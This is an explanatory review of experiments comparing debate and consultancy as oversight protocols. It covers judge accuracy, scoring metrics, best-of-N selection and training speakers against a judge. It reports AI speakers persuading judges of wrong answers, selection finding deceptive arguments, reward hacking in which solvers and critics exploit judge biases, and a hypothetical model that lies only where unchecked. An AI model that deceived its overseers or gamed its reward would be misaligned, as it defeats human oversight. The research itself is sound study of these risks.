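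Most of that change comes from the consultant. The model's answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text tasks, so a judge that approved every answer would score 88%. Judges were far more likely to notice a wrong answer after a debate, but wrong answers were too rare for this to outweigh a small loss of accuracy on right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that adding an opponent makes the judge 30 points more accurate on wrong answers and 5 points less accurate on right ones. With 88% of the answers right, debate gains 3.6 points and loses 4.4, so overall accuracy falls slightly even though the judge catches many more errors.

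When consultants argued for a wrong answer, judges also found open consultants harder to catch than assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a model choosing its own answer tends to be wrong on difficult questions, whereas a model assigned an answer by coin toss also has to defend wrong answers to easy questions. A sincere mistake about a hard question may mislead a judge more than an assigned lie about an easy one, even though assigned consultancy is often called a worst case.

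Roger told Kenton and colleagues that he wasn't surprised. He regards open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and it can't correct a false belief. He also pointed out that his proposal relies on the trained consultant's choice, while they scored the judge's verdict. They preferred the verdict because it is the feedback a consultant would receive in training. Roger most wanted to know whether a model trained to convince would keep arguing for what it believes or switch to whatever is easiest to argue, but they couldn't answer that with their data.

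Debate sometimes keeps its lead when the baseline is open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used that baseline throughout, and debate led by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 with three of their five pairings.

### The case for assigned answers

In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher from an earlier consultancy experiment defended the coin toss because a judge that starts from even odds can't score well by deferring to a capable model, so its final score measures how much it learned from the speakers. The researcher never intended standard consultancy as a practical way to answer questions, and thought that open consultancy should be compared with an equally open debate, in which training also teaches the debater which answer to choose.

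The stronger reason to assign wrong answers is to test how well the judge resists deception. Today's models usually choose the right answer, partly because developers train them to be honest, so a high score in open consultancy may only reflect the consultant's honesty. A deceptive model could answer just as honestly on every question that someone might check and lie on the few that mattered. Experimenters who wait for such a lie may never see one, but by assigning wrong answers they can produce many and measure how often the judge would believe them.

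Only the sessions in which the advisor argues for a wrong answer measure how often a deceptive advisor would succeed. Averaging them with an equal number of honest sessions doesn't predict this, because a deceptive advisor might lie more or less than half the time. A judge that rejects 60% of false answers gives the same protection against them whether it accepts 70% or 95% of true ones, but its average score would be 65% in the first case and 77.5% in the second. Publishing the results for honest and deceptive sessions separately would let anyone work out the score for an advisor that is wrong on half, a tenth or a hundredth of comparable questions.

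### Measuring what the speaker gains from the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the speaker chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score over 90% with no oversight.

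Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much more the speaker gains by defending the true answer than the false one. Let *a* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a speaker defend it, and *b* the probability it gives the false answer after hearing a speaker defend that. Then

agent score difference = log *a* − log *b*.

With *a* at 80% and *b* at 60%, the difference is about 0.29. A positive value means that the speaker gets more reward for truth than for falsehood, so training on the judge's verdicts should encourage truthfulness. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the speaker completely, whether the speaker argues for the truth or a falsehood.

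This measure and accuracy can rank two protocols in opposite orders. Suppose the judge responds the same way to every question and, for accuracy, an answer counts as chosen when the judge gives it a probability above 50%.

| Protocol | *a* | *b* | Accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Second | 55% | 45% | 100% | 0.20 |

Under the first protocol, the judge believes honest and dishonest speakers alike, so it is right half the time. Under the second, its confidence in the speaker's answer ends slightly above 50% when the speaker is honest and slightly below 50% when the speaker is dishonest, so it is always right. The second protocol therefore has higher accuracy, but the first has a larger agent score difference, because telling the truth raises the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer by 30 points instead of 10. The second is better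 for a person who needs a verdict now, while the first may be better for a developer who wants to train an honest speaker.

The disagreement arises because accuracy turns probabilities into verdicts. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors, which avoid infinite values. Their printed formula then simplifies to 2 × (*a* − *b*). With the answer assigned by coin toss, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is

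*P* = ½ × (*a* + 1 − *b*),

so the agent score difference equals 4*P* − 2. It must rank protocols in the same order as *P*. The same equation holds for a simultaneous debate between identical speakers, where *b* is simply 1 − *a*. In this simple case the new measure multiplies the debate advantage in average probability by four and changes nothing else. The criticism therefore applies to open consultancy and to counts of verdicts, and much less to standard consultancy scored by probabilities.

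The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with five versions of stronger models as the speakers and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested debate, standard consultancy and a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for an assigned answer and can't ask questions. The last column converts their scores into average probabilities, assuming their software follows the printed formula.

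| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate beat consultancy by about 26 points on average, but the unaided judge by only about 4. Most of its lead over consultancy came from consultants lowering the judge's score. Hearing only one side can't alone explain that drop, because Propaganda was just as one-sided and left the judge's score almost unchanged.

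Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the speakers' instructions could also explain the result. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or their arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The Propaganda speakers got the debaters' instructions, which asked them to look for a plausible interpretation that made their answer right. Whichever explanation is correct, replacing the questioned consultant with a single written argument cut debate's lead from about 26 points to about 4.

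## Does selecting arguments with a judge model create part of the gap?

In the main experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of a speaker's argument at each turn, and the judge saw only the one that another copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. The main model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it read arguments that the same model had already selected for persuasiveness.

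The judge's answers are scored against the correct answers in the dataset, so selecting arguments can raise the judge's accuracy only if it helps speakers with the correct answer more than speakers with the wrong one. If selection does this in debate but helps speakers with the wrong answer more in consultancy, it widens the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy.

### How best-of-N works

Best-of-N means sampling N arguments and keeping the one that a model rates most persuasive. Each turn has three steps:

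1. The speaker reads the story and the transcript so far, then writes N arguments for its assigned answer.
2. A preference model, which can't see the story, rates how likely each argument is to make the judge choose that answer.
3. The experimenter adds the highest-rated argument to the transcript and throws the others away.

Debaters write simultaneously, so the opponent's argument for the round doesn't exist yet when the preference model picks arguments that look strong. According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied best-of-N in 2026, Khan and colleagues used a placeholder in place of the opponent's turn.

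Imagine a pool of M possible arguments, ranked from 1 (least persuasive) to M (most persuasive). Best-of-N keeps the argument ranked *r* with probability

(*r*/M)^N − ((*r* − 1)/M)^N.

The first term is the chance that none of the N samples ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. The judge sees an argument from the top tenth of the pool 10% of the time with one sample, 34% with four, and 81% with 16.

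Selection can only find arguments the model could already write. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo became more persuasive up to N = 16 and then levelled off, perhaps because the researchers also made the sampling more random at N = 32. Selected or revised arguments contained more verified quotations on average, so selection probably gave judges more evidence as well as more appealing prose.

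### Debate gained from selection and consultancy lost

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with a tournament among 20 debaters, which were versions of four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Debaters earned higher Elo ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating.

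Stronger selection had the opposite effect in consultancy. As N rose, incorrect consultants gained more in persuasiveness than correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that chatbot training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, including by finding deceptive approaches.

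These trends partly answer the question, because if selection raises the debate score and lowers the consultancy score, the 22-point advantage for model judges must be larger than the same speakers would have produced with unselected arguments.

Some of the decline in consultancy follows from the way win rates work, though. A consultant's win rate, *W*, is the average of the shares of correct and incorrect consultants that the judge accepts, *a* and *b*. Combining this with the earlier formula for the consultancy score, C, gives

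*a* = *W* + (C − ½)

*b* = *W* − (C − ½).

Since *a* can't exceed 100%, C can't exceed 150% − *W*. A judge that accepts 70% of consultants can score at most 80%, and a judge that accepts 90% can score at most 60%. At a win rate of 100%, the score has to be 50%, and Khan and colleagues added that point to the data when they fitted their trend line. Debate has no such ceiling, because copies of a model debating each other win half the time on average, however persuasive they become.

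The ceiling matters because the judge already accepted most of what consultants argued. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, a co-author of the self-play study by Arnesen and colleagues, says that the AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He appears to mean the judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. With a consultancy score of 54%, that would mean the judge accepted 94% of correct consultants and 86% of incorrect ones. Selecting more persuasive arguments could then barely raise acceptance of correct consultants but could still raise acceptance of incorrect ones, so it was bound to lower the consultancy score.

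### Changing the judge and changing the preference model

In debate, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and this trend doesn't depend on the judge and the preference model being the same. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both roles, so selection might have helped only because the two copies favored the same arguments. They therefore had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates. Win rates and accuracy varied by judge, but the trend held for all three.

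Selecting arguments with a judge model might affect the size of the gap. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges, but it was also the only one used to select the arguments. The same problem affects the earlier finding that debate's advantage grew with the judge's capability, because GPT-4-Turbo was also the most capable judge.

Khan and colleagues also kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but changed the preference model to GPT-4-Base. Debate accuracy fell, and persuasiveness predicted accuracy less well. They conclude that the two models have different preferences and recommend matching the preference model to the judge to maximize debate accuracy.

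There are at least two other explanations. GPT-4-Base has an extreme position bias and may be bad at picking arguments, in which case a good preference model from another family might do little harm. The researchers also reused the debaters' Elo ratings from the original tournament. They acknowledge that a debater may be more or less persuasive than its old rating implies when GPT-4-Base selects its arguments. Outdated ratings would weaken the correlation even if persuasive debaters still helped the judge.

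The test also covered only debate, so it can't show how much matching contributes to the debate advantage. Suppose a different preference model lowered the debate score from 76% to 73%. If it also made incorrect consultants less convincing, so that the consultancy score rose from 54% to 58%, the advantage would shrink from 22 points to 15. If the consultancy score fell by three points too, the advantage would stay at 22. Measuring that contribution would require two preference models of similar quality, each selecting arguments for both protocols, and two judges that each read all the transcripts.

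### Human judges and weaker speakers

Human judges provide a partial check, because GPT-4-Turbo, not a model of their preferences, selected the arguments they read. Debate's advantage with human judges was 10 points, less than half the figure for model judges. We would expect a smaller advantage if matching the selection model to the judge had inflated the model judges' result. But human judges also believed far fewer incorrect consultants, which could produce the same difference without any matching.

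The earlier trials with human judges are more informative. The first collected 567 judgements on 32 questions, and its speakers, an older version of GPT-4, used no selection or revision. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct chose the best of four arguments in the second trial, and GPT-4-Base did so in the fifth. Debate beat consultancy in all three. Selection therefore isn't necessary for debate to win with human judges, but the trials used different questions and instructions, so they can't show how much selection adds to debate's advantage. The first trial is hard to reconcile with Michael and colleagues' finding that debate had no advantage when GPT-4 spoke without selection.

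After the main experiment, Khan and colleagues tested two weaker speakers with human judges, using 32 questions and collecting 519 judgements. They still used GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model.

| Speaker | Arguments sampled per turn | Elo rating with model judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (main experiment) | 16 | 141 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 | 79 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 | −60 |

Both weaker models were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants. The judges' accuracy also depended less on whether the consultant was right, which suggests that they deferred less to the weaker consultants. In debate, judges were significantly less accurate with either weaker model than with GPT-4-Turbo. This supports the claim that more persuasive debaters help human judges too. But a weaker model also reads the story less well and invents more quotations, so persuasiveness may not be the cause.

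The two weaker speakers produced very similar results with people, even though their ratings were 139 points apart. Claude 2.1 was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo, yet people were much more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them. There is some overlap, though, because Liu and colleagues kept rewritten debates that swayed model judges, and those debates also swayed people. A model can probably select arguments that work on people, but less efficiently than it selects arguments that work on itself.

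### Training speakers on the judge's verdict

Best-of-N selection leaves the speaker model unchanged, whereas training uses the judge's verdict as a reward, so the speaker learns to produce whatever was rewarded. Arnesen and colleagues trained speakers this way for both debate and consultancy.

They sampled two speeches for the same side of a debate and estimated how confident the judge would be in that side by the end, by playing out the rest of the debate. They then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher expected confidence. The usual form of this method, direct preference optimization, records only which speech is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, setting the target probability of preferring the first speech to

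σ(γ × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the judge's expected confidence after each speech, γ is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When the judge barely distinguishes two speeches, the model learns only a slight preference. Nothing in the reward depends on which answer is correct.

Training raised only the debate score, by four points. Consultancy had got worse under best-of-N, but it didn't clearly get worse with training. The difference is probably due to the retrained judge, whose acceptance rate rose only from 36% to about 50% as the consultants trained. If its accuracy stayed near the 68% average, the formulas above imply that it went from accepting about 54% of correct consultants and 18% of incorrect ones to about 68% and 32%. Both kinds of consultant would then have become more convincing by the same amount, about 14 points.

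So the fall in consultancy accuracy seems to require a judge that already believes almost everyone. The rise in debate accuracy is the more robust trend because it held when the judge changed. But it still comes from a matched design, in which the same judge supplied the reward and produced the accuracy scores.

### Does a critic protect the judge?

Later experiments let the model write its own answer and measured whether training made those answers more accurate. They don't measure the debate advantage directly, because a model's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. In their single-speaker baseline, a bare form of open consultancy, one model submits a solution and nobody criticizes it. None assigned a consultant to argue for a wrong answer.

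Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a cheap substitute for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per problem. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which gave its verdict without reasoning first. The 28 problems covered programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic lowered approval and raised accuracy. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. The researchers caution that they may not have applied enough selection to see a benefit from a better critic.

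*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used actual reinforcement learning. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters used in RLHF. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in favour of its solution. In the debate version, the solver model also learned to act as a critic, and its reward in that role was the share of verdicts against the solution.

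With no critic, reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the verdicts tracked the truth less closely. The judge's written checks also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer. The table gives each method's highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the solutions |
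|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers admit that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at that point.

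Kenton and colleagues also had the judge pick the better of two separate solutions. Like double consultancy, this lets the judge compare two sides without any exchange between them, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than with one solution. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic. That conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is enough, perhaps because training optimizes solutions much more strongly than choosing among 50 does.

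A critic can exploit the judge too. When its critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers restored the balance by capping critiques at between 50 and 150 words, but the cap also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default.

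The judge's design affected how much debate was needed. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable when the judge was barred from reasoning and limited to 50 words. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply had shown no benefit.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Their experiment also had a single-speaker baseline. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with unfounded objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy, since the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Whatever the cause, the solutions improved without better verdicts from the judge, so whether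 the training seemed to succeed could depend on which of the two an experimenter measured.

### Random errors and systematic errors

If a judge consistently overrates a certain kind of argument, both best-of-N selection and training will find that kind, but no argument can reliably exploit random errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that models trained against judges without an answer key became more convincing but no more accurate, and that best-of-N had the same effect without training. Zhou also notes that approval can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. If 90% are right, the gap is at most 10 points, because a judge can't approve more than 100% of answers. Hard questions therefore leave the most room for exploitation.

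An opponent removes this danger only if the judge takes the opponent's arguments into account. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The argument is about debate and doesn't compare it experimentally with consultancy, but it does show a limit of experiments that assign answers to speakers, including those of Carro and colleagues. These experiments measure a judge's average performance, not its performance on the claims a dishonest speaker would seek out.

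Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models on debates, after giving each juror a true or false belief. Increasing a jury from three to seven copies of one model didn't significantly improve its accuracy (54% and 56%), as one would expect if copies make the same errors. Discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006), while juries of identical models went from 51% to 48%. The diverse jurors differed in both their underlying models and their assigned personal profiles, so either could account for the improvement.
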